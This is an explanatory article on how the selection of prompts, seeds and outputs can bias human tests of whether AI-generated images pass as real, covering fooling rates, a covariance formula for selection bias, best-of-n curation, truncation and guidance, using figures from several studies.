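# Sampling bias in tests of generative models: how the choice of images and prompts can flatter a model

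## How people test whether generated images look real

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from many examples, such as photographs, how to produce new items of the same kind. The most familiar ones turn a written description into an image or a short video. To find out how realistic the results are, researchers usually mix some of them with real photographs, show the mixture to people, and count how often people can tell which is which. The count depends on the model, but also on which outputs and photographs the researchers choose. When that choice makes the model's outputs seem more realistic than they usually are, the test has sampling bias.

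### From one prompt to many outputs

A prompt is the instruction a user gives the model, usually text, sometimes with an image attached. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. A random number generator produces the noise from a starting value called the seed. Using the same prompt, seed and settings reproduces the same picture, while changing only the seed gives a different picture of the same description.

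The choice of seed affects how generated images look. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of diffusion models, found that certain seeds consistently produced grayscale images, prominent areas of sky or borders around the picture. Seeds also affected the position, size and apparent distance of objects. These effects were so regular that a classifier could identify the seed from an image with over 99.9% accuracy. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that some seeds gave significantly more accurate compositions, with the right number of objects in the right places.

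This partly explains why one prompt yields both good and bad pictures. If the prompt asks for a man eating pizza in a park, one seed may produce a picture that hides most of his fingers, while another may show all ten around the slice, giving the model far more chances to make mistakes. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measured this variation for models from 2024. In one case, they ran a single prompt twelve times through Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and showed people all the results. For the most convincing picture, 42% of the answers correctly said that it was AI-generated, compared with 59% for the middle one and 83% for the least convincing. Someone who saw only the most convincing picture would therefore judge Stable Diffusion very differently from someone who saw only the least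 convincing.

### The real-or-generated test

In the simplest test, a judge sees one item at a time and gives it one of two labels. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) used this method on a website, where people saw a portrait and answered REAL or AI. The generated portraits came from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Each item is called a stimulus, and all the items together, generated and human-made, are the stimulus set. Some researchers build the set in pairs. The set in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) consists of 47 real photographs, a generated image to match each one, and three more generated images.

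*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) describes an early version of this test, in which Denton and colleagues asked volunteers in 2015 to sort real from generated images at viewing times between 50 and 2,000 milliseconds. They were testing generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of model in which one network produces images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Volunteers judged about 40% of the images from their best model to be real, compared with 10% or less for the original GAN and over 90% for actual photographs. Some researchers instead ask people directly whether an image looks photorealistic. Kamali and colleagues avoid that question because people may shape their opinions to suit what they think the experimenter wants, whereas a label of real or generated is either right or wrong.

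The test measures detection accuracy and the fooling rate. Detection accuracy is the share of judgments that correctly label an item as real or generated. The fooling rate is the share of judgments of generated items that label them real, or 100% minus the accuracy on those items. If real and generated items are equally common, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, which is the chance level.

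Someone who guesses whether each of ten images is real has an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 1%, of getting at least nine right. Among the 15,205 people who labelled ten or more images for Kamali and colleagues, 34% got at least nine of their first ten right, so people could tell at least some of the 2024 images from photographs.

The chance level is harder to determine when a test has unequal numbers of real and generated images. The main set of images used by Kamali and colleagues had 450 generated images and 149 real ones, so a judge who answered "AI" for every image would have scored 75%. Partway through the experiment, the team switched to showing real and generated images equally often.

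A single accuracy figure can mislead even when half the items are real and half are generated. The table gives the scores of four imaginary judges who each see such a mixture.

| Judge | Accuracy on real items | Accuracy on generated items | Overall accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything generated | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Calls everything real | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
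| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gets three in four of each kind right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The first three judges cannot tell real images from generated ones, so their overall accuracy is 50%. Yet their fooling rates range from 0% to 100%. A researcher who reported only the fooling rate could present the same model as a complete failure or a complete success, depending on which judge took the test.

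Real judges are less extreme, but they still tend to favour one answer. Participants in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues began by calling 63% of images fake, presumably because they had come to a website about spotting fakes, and this bias shrank after a few images. Training can also change the bias. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 32 US government analysts took a 30-minute course, and their overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points. Most of that gain came from a 14.2-point rise in accuracy on real photographs, so reporting accuracy on generated images alone would have left out most of the benefit.

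### HYPE, a test with random sampling

Early tests differed so much in their details that nobody could compare the results. In *HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation), Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this with a standard procedure, which is still a good example of how to keep people's preferences out of the selection of images. They took 5,000 images generated by each model and 5,000 real images from its training data, then randomly drew 50 of each for every judge. They told judges about the equal split because crowd workers talk on forums, and some would otherwise have known about it while others did not. Thirty paid judges assessed each model, after passing a qualifying round in which they had to identify at least 65% of each kind correctly.

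Because the images are chosen at random, a judge's 50 generated images differ from the 5,000 only by chance, and statistics can estimate how much this affects the score. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly resampled their judges to estimate how much the score would vary if they ran the test again. For StyleGAN, then one of the best generators of faces, the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.2% to 53.1%.

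The HYPE score is the share of wrong labels on real and generated images together, so it is neither detection accuracy nor the fooling rate. StyleGAN scored 50.7% on celebrities' faces at 64 by 64 pixels, about what guessing would give. Judges labelled 62.2% of the generated faces real, and they did the same for 60.7% of the real photographs, getting the other 39.3% wrong. They could hardly tell the two apart at that size, and they answered "real" about three times in five whichever they saw. Taken alone, the 62.2% could wrongly suggest that the generated faces were more convincing than photographs.

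The result of a test on randomly sampled images also depends on what they are sampled from. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN on larger faces with and without the "truncation trick", a setting that makes faces cleaner but less varied by keeping the model's random starting values close to the middle of their range. Judges were wrong 27.6% of the time with the trick and 19.0% without it. Both sets were drawn at random from StyleGAN, and both results are correct, but they describe different collections of faces.

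Borji raises a related worry about the real-or-generated test in general. A model that produces only a narrow range of typical images, or that has memorised some of its training photographs, can fool judges very well. Because the judges see one picture at a time, they have little chance of noticing what the model never produces. Zhou and colleagues accept the point and suggest measuring variety separately with an automated score.

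### Four choices made before anyone looks

By the time the first judge sees an image, the researchers have settled four things:

1. The subjects and prompts. In the HYPE tests, judges mislabelled 18.4% of images when the subject was a lemon and 1.9% when it was a baseball player, with the same model (BigGAN) and the same settings.
2. The outputs to keep. Zhou and colleagues drew theirs at random. Kamali and colleagues made over 3,000 images for their main experiment and kept 450 that did not look AI-generated at first glance.
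3. The human-made items. These can come from the model's own training data, as in HYPE, or from a search by the research team. Kamali and colleagues collected their 149 photographs online and checked details such as the photographer and publisher of each.
4. The viewing conditions, such as how long judges may look and on what screen.

Viewing time is the easiest of these to vary while holding everything else fixed, and Kamali and colleagues assigned it at random. Judges correctly labelled 72% of generated images when given one second, 77% with five, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty. Accuracy on real photographs also started at 72% but stopped improving at about five seconds, perhaps because judges used the extra time to look for errors that photographs do not contain. Zhou and colleagues used the same effect in a second version of HYPE. It shortens the exposure when a judge keeps answering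 correctly and lengthens it after mistakes, until it settles on the shortest exposure at which that judge can still do the task. This averaged 439 milliseconds for StyleGAN's small celebrity faces and fell to the minimum of 100 milliseconds for two weaker models.

Other conditions are harder to control when judges work from home. Borji includes screen size, distance from the screen, motivation, age, mood, and whether judges learn after each answer if they were right.

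Published figures disagree, which is unsurprising given how many choices a study involves. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online Microsoft quiz and found that 62% were correct. Kamali and colleagues report 76% accuracy on generated images and 74% on real ones, after excluding 72 images, nearly all of them generated, that judges had found too easy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people correctly judged 85.7% of real faces and 84.7% of portraits generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. These studies used different models and also differed in nearly every other respect.

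The main current result comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. The fooling rate has therefore risen from 29% to 46%.

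People may well be close to being unable to tell generated images from photographs, but the 54% alone doesn't show this because it covers only generated images. If the same people also called about half of the photographs AI-generated, they were guessing. If they did so for only one photograph in ten, they could still tell the difference fairly well but were reluctant to call an image AI-generated.

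Readers would also want to know what the prompts asked for and who wrote them, how many outputs each model produced per prompt, and whether anyone chose among them. They would need to know where the photographs came from and whether they showed the same sorts of scene as the generated images. For the comparison over time, these conditions also have to be the same for old and new models. If the newer images were the best of several attempts and the older ones were first attempts, some of the 17-point drop would be due to that selection.

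## What makes a set of test images biased

How far a selection of images distorts a test depends on how often people take each image for real and how likely each image is to be included. If the most convincing images are also the most likely to be included, the model looks more realistic than it usually is. Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this distortion, which they needed for cases where people who answer a questionnaire differ from those who don't, and it applies equally well to images.

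### The covariance formula

The target population is all the outputs that the test's conclusion should cover. For each output x, let r(x) be its fooling rate and s(x) its chance of entering the test. Let E[r] and E[s] be the averages of r and s over the whole population, with every output counted equally. The researchers want to know E[r], the true mean fooling rate. We can work out in four steps how far their test's result will be from E[r].

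1. Imagine that the researchers put together their stimulus set many times in the same way. Item x appears in a share s(x) of these sets, so its fooling rate counts towards the overall result with weight s(x).
2. The average result is therefore a weighted mean, the sum of r(x)s(x) over all items divided by the sum of s(x). Dividing top and bottom by the number of items turns this into E[rs] / E[s].
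3. Subtracting the true mean leaves the bias: E[rs] / E[s] − E[r] = (E[rs] − E[r]E[s]) / E[s].
4. The top of this fraction is the definition of the covariance of r and s, so

bias = Cov(r, s) / E[s]

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Here it is positive if items with above-average fooling rates tend to have above-average chances of entering the test, and the test then flatters the model. If it is negative, the test makes the model look worse than it is. It is zero if every item has the same chance of entering, as in a simple random sample, or if every item has the same fooling rate. It is also zero if both vary but show no overall tendency to rise or fall together.

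The formula is exact if every set has the same number of items, and a close approximation for large sets whose size varies. *Science and survey management* credits this version, which uses chances of inclusion, to Bethlehem's 1988 work. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives another version for a single set that already exists. He replaces s(x) with 1 for items in the set and 0 for the rest. This gives the set's actual error, including the part due to chance, without any assumptions about how the set was chosen. He traces the algebra to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross.

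### A worked example

Suppose that a model's users have made 1,000 images, and that a research team tests 100 of them.

| Kind of image | Number in the population | Fooling rate | Number in the test | Chance of entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 500 | 50% | 80 | 16% |
| Groups of people | 300 | 30% | 20 | 6.7% |
| Scenes with text | 200 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

The true mean is 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 36%. The test gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%, which is ten percentage points too high.

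The formula gives the same answer. E[rs] is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16 for the portraits plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.067 for the groups, which is 0.046. E[r]E[s] is 0.36 × 0.10, which is 0.036. The covariance is the difference, 0.010, and dividing it by the average chance of 0.10 gives 0.10, or ten points.

The ten points of bias can also be divided among the kinds of image. Each kind contributes its share of the population, times its fooling rate minus 36%, times its chance of entering minus 10%, all divided by 10%. The missing text scenes, which no judge saw, account for 5.2 points, more than half of the bias. The surplus of portraits accounts for 4.2 and the shortage of groups for 0.6.

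The team in this example didn't choose flattering portraits. It could have drawn its 80 portraits blindly from the 500, and every image in the test would be an ordinary output of the model. If the team had also picked better portraits, with a fooling rate of 60%, the test would have reported 54%.

A lopsided mix can also be harmless. If a test has 60% portraits, 10% groups and 30% text scenes, all three shares are wrong, but the result is still 36% because the extra portraits and the extra text scenes cancel out. The same set would give a wrong estimate of how many of the model's images contain text. *Science and survey management* points out that bias belongs to a particular estimate, so one survey can be right about some things and wrong about others.

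Researchers who know the true mix of images can sometimes correct a biased set by giving more weight to the under-represented kinds. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), this works if an image's chance of being included depends only on what the researchers have observed, such as the kind of scene. It fails in the example because the test contains no text scenes to weight. It also fails if someone chose the images for how real they looked, because the chosen portraits then differ from the rejected ones in realism, the quality the test measures.

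The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) gives an example of this bias from ordinary polling. People who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overestimate how many people volunteer. This difference in response also exists within demographic groups, so adjusting for demographics does not remove the bias.

### Why a bigger test does not help

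Meng rewrites the formula as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between whether an item is in the test and its fooling rate, f is the fraction of the population that the test includes, and σ is the standard deviation of the fooling rates across items. If all images of the same kind have the same fooling rate, σ in the example is 15.6 points. The test includes a tenth of the population, so the square root is 3, and an error of ten points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21.

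An image generator can make almost unlimited outputs, so f is usually tiny. Suppose the 80 portraits and 20 groups came from a million images with the same mix. The error is still ten points, but the square root is now about 100 and the correlation is only 0.006. Few people would notice such a weak link between how real an image looks and whether it gets into the test.

Meng estimates a correlation of similar size, about −0.005, for a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, an estimate of Trump's share based on 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than one based on about 400 voters chosen at random.

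The correlation between whether an image was selected and whether it fools people can't be measured from the selected images alone. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains that it depends on how the selected items differ from the rest, which the sample doesn't contain. Researchers could check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against official figures, as *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes, but there are no official figures for how often a model's images fool people. The nearest substitute is to show the same sort of judges a random sample of the model's outputs, drawn before any selection.

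### Other ways a result can be wrong

Even a properly random test seldom gives exactly the true mean. If the team drew 100 images at random from a large collection with the mix in the example, the result would typically be about 1.6 points too high or too low. With 400 images, this random sampling error would shrink to 0.8 points. The lopsided test would still be ten points off with 400 images, and its smaller margin of error would make the wrong result look more certain.

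*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that random sampling pushes the correlation towards zero as the population grows, while other sampling methods don't guarantee this. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) proves that if people's readiness to respond depends on the answer they would give, the correlation settles at a nonzero value, however large the population.

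Luck matters much more when a test has very few items, and adding judges does not reduce its effect. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe experiments on whether jurors believe children less than adults. Researchers usually filmed just one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony, and their findings contradicted one another. Wells and Windschitl work through an example in which adults are more credible on average, but the ranges for children and adults overlap by half. A randomly chosen child would seem more credible than a randomly chosen adult 10.7% of the time, and in those cases even a thousand jurors would only confirm the wrong conclusion. Anyone who compares two image generators using one picture from each runs the same risk.

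Researchers can choose a biased set of images without intending to mislead anyone. They may write the prompts that come to mind first, or throw out broken-looking images because including them seems unfair to the model. Wells and Windschitl found that even trained people overlook the problem. They sent psychologists an account of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 passers-by for directions. People helped the man 88% of the time and the woman 57%, and the stated conclusion was that the gender of the person asking made the difference. But with only one man and one woman, any other difference between them could explain the result. The psychologists were asked to list any flaws they saw, and 8% of the faculty members who read this version noticed this one. When the account named the pair as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% of faculty noticed it.

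Looking for typical examples doesn't protect against bias either. Beethoven and the Rolling Stones seem typical of classical and rock music, but Wells and Windschitl suspect that both are closer to the ideal of their category than to its average. Someone looking for a typical generated portrait could easily choose an unusually good one.

Training on the test set is a different problem from selection bias. If a developer trains a model on the prompts or pictures in a test, the model does better on those items than on similar ones it wasn't trained on. This changes the fooling rates, r(x), while selection changes only s(x). Researchers can separate the two by writing new prompts in the same way as the old ones. The advantage from training should largely disappear, but if the old prompts were mostly for portraits, the new ones will be too, and the selection bias will remain. *Replicating Studies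 in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new but comparable stimuli in repeat experiments to check that the first result did not depend on quirks of the original set, but this check cannot detect a bias that both sets share.

Publication bias concerns whole studies. Suppose ten teams each test 100 randomly drawn images, and only the team with the highest fooling rate publishes. None of the ten teams used a biased set of images, yet the published rate will average about 38% when the true rate is 36%.

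### Sampling images as carefully as people

All these calculations take the target population as given, but researchers have to choose it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought that his colleagues had neglected this choice. They were careful about which people they tested but took hardly any care over which objects or situations they showed them, and they still generalised their results to both. He called this a "double standard", according to a 2022 essay from the Brunswik Society.

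Brunswik's alternative was representative design, which ideally means drawing stimuli at random from the environment that the conclusion is about. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) describe in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* how he tried it in 1944. Over four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, 180 times in all. Brunswik conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but Hoffrage and Hertwig quote his view that it represented life better than any laboratory design could.

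Random sampling is easy with a generative model, since a short program can produce a hundred random outputs. The remaining difficulty is saying precisely what population the sample comes from, a problem Brunswik admitted he had not solved in 1944. For images, this mostly means deciding whose prompts to use.

Research on overconfidence shows how much the choice of test items can affect results. Psychologists had repeatedly found that people were too sure of their answers to questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting compared selected questions of this sort with questions about randomly drawn German cities. On the selected questions, people were on average 66.7% confident and 52.9% correct, a gap of 13.8 points. On the random ones, they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% correct. Dhami and colleagues report a later review of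 130 data sets, in which overconfidence was close to zero on representative questions, even after the reviewers allowed for difficulty.

People who recognise generated images by their garbled lettering or odd hands will do worse in a test than they would on a random sample if the researcher has thrown out most of the images with those faults. The same thing can happen in a quiz about which of two cities is larger. Cities with busy airports tend to be larger, so a person who goes by airports does reasonably well on random pairs. But Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports and Baltimore does not, and Baltimore was the more populous. A quiz full of such exceptions makes a sensible rule look unreliable.

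The effect could be smaller for images than for quiz questions. Dhami and colleagues mention studies of visual perception by James Cutting and others that found little or no difference between representative and selected stimuli. They suggest that perception depends less on the selection than reasoning does. Judging whether an image is real involves both perception and reasoning, because people form a first impression and then look for mistakes. The twelve Stable Diffusion pictures made from one prompt are more direct evidence for this task, though, and people found some of them much harder to recognise than others.

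*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that psychologists have been choosing stimuli with the wrong aim for at least 60 years. It argues that stimuli need to produce an effect for the reason the researcher has in mind, but don't need to resemble the ones left out, and that five to ten well-chosen stimuli are often enough.

Simonsohn also recommends that researchers look at the result for each stimulus, because an average can hide large differences between stimuli. He reanalysed an experiment in which students picked partners from photographs, some showing people in expansive "power poses". The original paper reported that the pose made no difference for Black partners, whom students chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. Yet the pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual partners. Students chose one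 man 47% of the time in a constrained pose and 13% in an expansive one.

His argument fits experiments about causes. A researcher who wants to know whether garbled text reveals that an image is generated can show the same ten scenes with clean and with garbled text, and it hardly matters how common such scenes are. But a statement such as "people identify generated images 54% of the time" reports an average, which has no clear meaning until someone says what it is an average over. Brunswik's demand still applies to such claims. Under both approaches, researchers should choose stimuli by a procedure that others can repeat. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Simonsohn and his co-authors, describes the usual selection in psychology as "unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible" and proposes a form of stratified sampling to replace it.

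### Three possible target populations

A test might aim to represent the first image a typical user gets. Researchers would then need a random sample of the prompts users type, one new seed for each, and a rule that every result goes into the test, including failures such as six-fingered hands. This would show how often the model produces something convincing in everyday use. Getting the prompts is the main obstacle, because usually only the company that runs the model has a full record of them.

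The images that circulate online are a different population from all the images that models generate, because people choose which ones to post. They don't always choose the most realistic picture, because some post an image for its beauty and others for an obvious error, such as a horse with five legs. Researchers also have to decide whether a picture that a million people saw should count once or a million times.

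A harder problem is that researchers can collect only images they know to be generated. If they identify these by eye, they miss the most convincing ones. Images that fool more people are then less likely to enter the test set, so the covariance between fooling rate and chance of inclusion is negative, and the test understates how often circulating images fool people. Researchers can avoid this by using the labels that some generators embed in their files, but only for images that still carry them.

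A test can also evaluate the best image that a patient deceiver could pick from a model's output. It needs to specify how many images the deceiver can choose from, because the best of 12 is not comparable to the best of 1,200. The result also depends on who picks, because deceivers choose what looks convincing to them, which may not fool others.

Whether a stimulus set is biased depends on which of these targets the test is meant to estimate. Among the twelve Stable Diffusion pictures, the most convincing had a fooling rate of 58% and the middle one 41%. A test that showed only the most convincing picture would give an accurate fooling rate for a deceiver who makes twelve attempts at that prompt and picks the best. It would overstate the rate for a user's first attempt by about 17 points.

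### The argument that deceivers curate too

Curation means that people select some outputs and reject others before a test. Researchers who show only their most convincing images can defend this as follows:

1. The purpose of the test is to find out how well people would resist deception with generated images.
2. Deceivers make many images and use the most convincing ones.
3. So the generated images that people meet in an attempted deception are curated.
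4. A test should show people the kind of images that they would meet in the situation it is about.
5. Therefore the test should use curated images, and a random sample would understate the danger.

This is a good argument. Its fourth premise is Brunswik's principle, so someone who accepts representative design cannot dismiss curated tests without considering them. But the first premise holds only for some tests. For example, an advertising agency choosing between two generators wants to know what they usually produce, and deception is irrelevant to that choice.

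Some deceivers probably select their images more carefully than others. Someone forging a single photograph of a politician has good reason to look through hundreds of attempts, but someone who needs profile pictures for a thousand fake accounts may take whatever the model produces. If researchers test hand-picked images on the grounds that deceivers hand-pick theirs, the test is justified only if the researchers are about as selective as the deceivers they have in mind.

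Deceivers also have less freedom than researchers to choose a subject, because it has to fit their story. A person who wants to show a politician taking an envelope in a crowded restaurant cannot switch to a close-up portrait just because the model is better at those. The argument may therefore justify picking the best of many restaurant scenes, but not leaving groups or text out of a test.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is only about what someone can achieve with the model, not how often the model achieves it or how much effort or expense that takes. Suppose two models each produce 200 images. Every image from the first has a fooling rate of 58%. One image from the second also has a rate of 58%, but the other 199 have a rate of 10%. A test that uses only the best image from each model reports 58% for both, although the second model's mean is just over 10%.

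In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equally long lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion is robust, but *Visions of rationality* (Chase, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1998) points out that vision scientists do not conclude from it that people are generally bad at judging length. Similarly, a collection of images that fool nearly everyone shows that the model can produce such images, but it doesn't show how many of the model's other outputs would also fool people.

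The time it takes to find a convincing image also matters to people who want to deceive. With the second model, someone who spends five seconds on each picture needs about 17 minutes on average to find a convincing one. That would hardly discourage a person forging evidence for a court case, but finding pictures for a thousand fake accounts would take nearly 280 hours. If researchers state how many images they made for each one they kept, readers can tell whether a model reached a fooling rate of 58% on the first attempt or needed 200 attempts per image.

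## Picking the best outputs from the same prompt

Best-of-n selection means running the same prompt n times and keeping the most convincing result. It takes patience but no special skill, and software can do it too. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much it can change a test's result.

### The chance of at least one convincing image

Suppose one in ten of a model's outputs is convincing. If researchers made 20 images for every prompt, the probability that all 20 were unconvincing would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they then showed judges only the best image for each prompt, the judges would see a convincing image for about 88% of the prompts, even though only 10% of the model's outputs are convincing.

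If one output in a hundred is convincing, the chance of getting at least one convincing output is 18% with 20 attempts and 90% with 230.

These figures assume that every prompt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that half of the prompts succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. One output in ten is still convincing overall, but 20 attempts at a randomly chosen prompt now produce at least one convincing image only 49% of the time, because more attempts don't help with the prompts that never succeed. Even when the 20 include a convincing image, the person choosing may well pick a different one.

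### A formula for the gain

Images are not simply convincing or unconvincing, since fooling rates can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. The gain from selection is the difference between the average fooling rate of the kept images and the average for all of them. Animal breeders use a formula of the same form to predict how much they gain by breeding only from their best animals:

gain = i × c × σ

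The selection intensity, i, measures how choosy the curator is. The correlation c measures how well the curator's ranking agrees with the judges' verdicts. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the fooling rates. The formula follows in three steps:

1. The curator scores every image for how real it looks. We rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
2. If fooling rates rise in a straight line with the score, an image with score v has an expected fooling rate of c × σ × v above the average.
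3. The selection intensity is the average score of the kept images, so their average fooling rate is i × c × σ above the average for all images.

This is a special case of the covariance formula in which the test includes every image above the curator's cut-off and none below it.

If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top half gives an intensity of 0.80, and keeping the top 1% gives 2.67. For the top 15%, the cut-off is 1.04 standard deviations above the average, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.233. Dividing that height by 0.15 gives an intensity of about 1.55.

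The fooling rates of the twelve Stable Diffusion pictures of a man eating pizza give a rough value for σ. They ran from 17% to 58%, a range of 41 points. Twelve random draws from a bell curve typically span about 3.3 standard deviations, so σ for that prompt was around 13 points. The table uses this value to estimate what a curator could gain by keeping one image per prompt.

| Attempts per prompt | Selection intensity | Gain with a perfect eye (c = 1) | Gain with a mediocre eye (c = 0.5) |
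|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 12 | 1.63 | 21 points | 11 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 24 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 33 points | 16 points |
| 512 | 3.04 | 40 points | 20 points |

The first 12 attempts add more to the fooling rate than the next 500. A curator with perfect judgment gains more from 12 attempts than one with mediocre judgment gains from 512. These figures are approximate, because fooling rates cannot exceed 100% and don't follow a bell curve exactly. For 12 attempts, the formula predicts a gain of 21 points, but the best actual picture beat the middle one by 17.

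*GenAI-Bench* (2024) illustrates how much the gain from picking the best image depends on how well the selector ranks the candidates. It compared automatic scorers that each chose the best of nine images for a prompt. The most successful, VQAScore, raised the prompt-matching score of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 by 0.30 and that of SD-XL, a version of Stable Diffusion, by 0.27. These gains were two to three times those of the next-best scorer, PickScore. Both scorers chose from the same number of images, so the difference came from the quality of their rankings.

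The formula also implies that selection improves the results very little for a model whose outputs all look equally real or equally fake. Newer models may therefore gain less from selection than the uneven models of 2024 did, if their outputs are more consistent.

### Selection built into the software

Developers were automating selection well before image generators became popular. The truncation trick, which raised StyleGAN's scores in the HYPE tests, first became widely known through *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced BigGAN. BigGAN learned to make images from random numbers drawn from a bell curve. When generating images, the software redrew any number further from zero than a chosen threshold. A lower threshold gave better individual images but less variety.

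Brock and colleagues measured this trade-off with two automatic scores. The Inception Score is higher when an image classifier confidently recognises what the pictures show, but a lack of variety does not lower it for a model like BigGAN. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, compares the whole collection with real photographs, so missing variety raises it. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, BigGAN without truncation had an Inception Score of 99 and an FID of 8.7. Mild truncation improved both, to 127 and 7.7. At the setting with the highest Inception Score, the same network scored 206, well above the 166 that real photographs get, but its FID worsened to 25. Someone who saw only the Inception Score could have thought the model was twice as good.

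StyleGAN used a gentler version. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that its truncation moves every face part of the way towards an average face, and that the strongest setting produces only that face. In the HYPE tests on large faces, Zhou and colleagues found a fooling rate of 28.4% with truncation and 18.5% without it. Judges also needed 363 milliseconds to recognise the truncated faces, compared with 241 for the untruncated ones.

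Truncation is harder to detect than best-of-n selection because the software rejects starting values before generating any images, so researchers who use it can truthfully say they discarded no images.

Many diffusion models have a comparable setting, called guidance, which makes the output follow the prompt or category more strictly. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, included one model at two guidance strengths in a test of 41 models. They drew the images at random and collected about 207,000 answers from more than a thousand people. With stronger guidance, the share of wrong labels on real and generated images together rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, but variety fell. By one estimate, 100 images of the same category had as much variety as about 14 completely different images with weak guidance and fewer than 6 with strong guidance.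 Most of the extra mistakes were on photographs. The fooling rate rose only from 30.7% to 33.0%, which could be due to chance.

Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) used best-of-n selection to test the first DALL-E in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated 512 images for each caption and used a second model, CLIP, to pick the image it scored as the best match. Five people then voted between that image and one from DF-GAN, an earlier model. DALL-E's image won the vote on realism for 90.0% of captions and the vote on matching the caption for 93.3%.

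Ramesh and colleagues note that nobody picked images or captions by hand, but the 90% is still a result for DALL-E and CLIP together. It doesn't measure how often people would have preferred the first image that DALL-E produced. CLIP scored images on how well they matched the caption, not on realism, so the images it selected could in principle have been no more realistic than the rest. However, they also found that both the Inception Score and the FID improved as CLIP had more images to choose from. The improvement slowed after 32 images, as we would expect from the formula.

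A year later, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reported experiments with 16 images per prompt, ranked in a similar way. By the formula, 16 images give almost 60% of the selection intensity of 512, with about 3% as many images to generate and rank.

Researchers have since turned the method into a general way to use more computing power on each picture. In the simplest version in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), the software makes images from many random starting noises and keeps the one that an automatic scorer, called a verifier, rates highest. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) compares verifiers that each pick the best of 195 images. A small, fast verifier was good enough for prompts about colours and similar features, but complicated scenes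 called for a larger one.

A long search can also favour images that suit the verifier's biases without being any better, a problem that *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) describes as "verifier hacking". In the formula's terms, the straight line from step 2 flattens at high scores, so the gain stops growing although the scores keep rising. The paper's remedy is to start from one noise sample and search its neighbourhood in small steps, instead of taking the top-scoring image from a large random batch.

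If a company builds such a search into its product, every image that users see is the best of several. A random sample of those images would describe the product fairly, but it would overstate how well the underlying model performs without the search.

### Do judges take unusual pictures for fakes?

Truncation and guidance both make pictures more typical. They could raise the fooling rate because typical pictures contain fewer mistakes, or because people distrust unusual ones. If distrust were the reason, a model would do worse in human tests simply for producing varied pictures.

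Stein and colleagues looked for this effect in real images, where odd features can't be a generator's mistakes. They took 2,000 images from each of four standard collections, and about 13 people judged each image. They compared the share of people who called an image fake with its "rarity score", which measures how unusual the image is within its collection. Because the score depends on how software measures similarity between images, they calculated it with two different neural networks.

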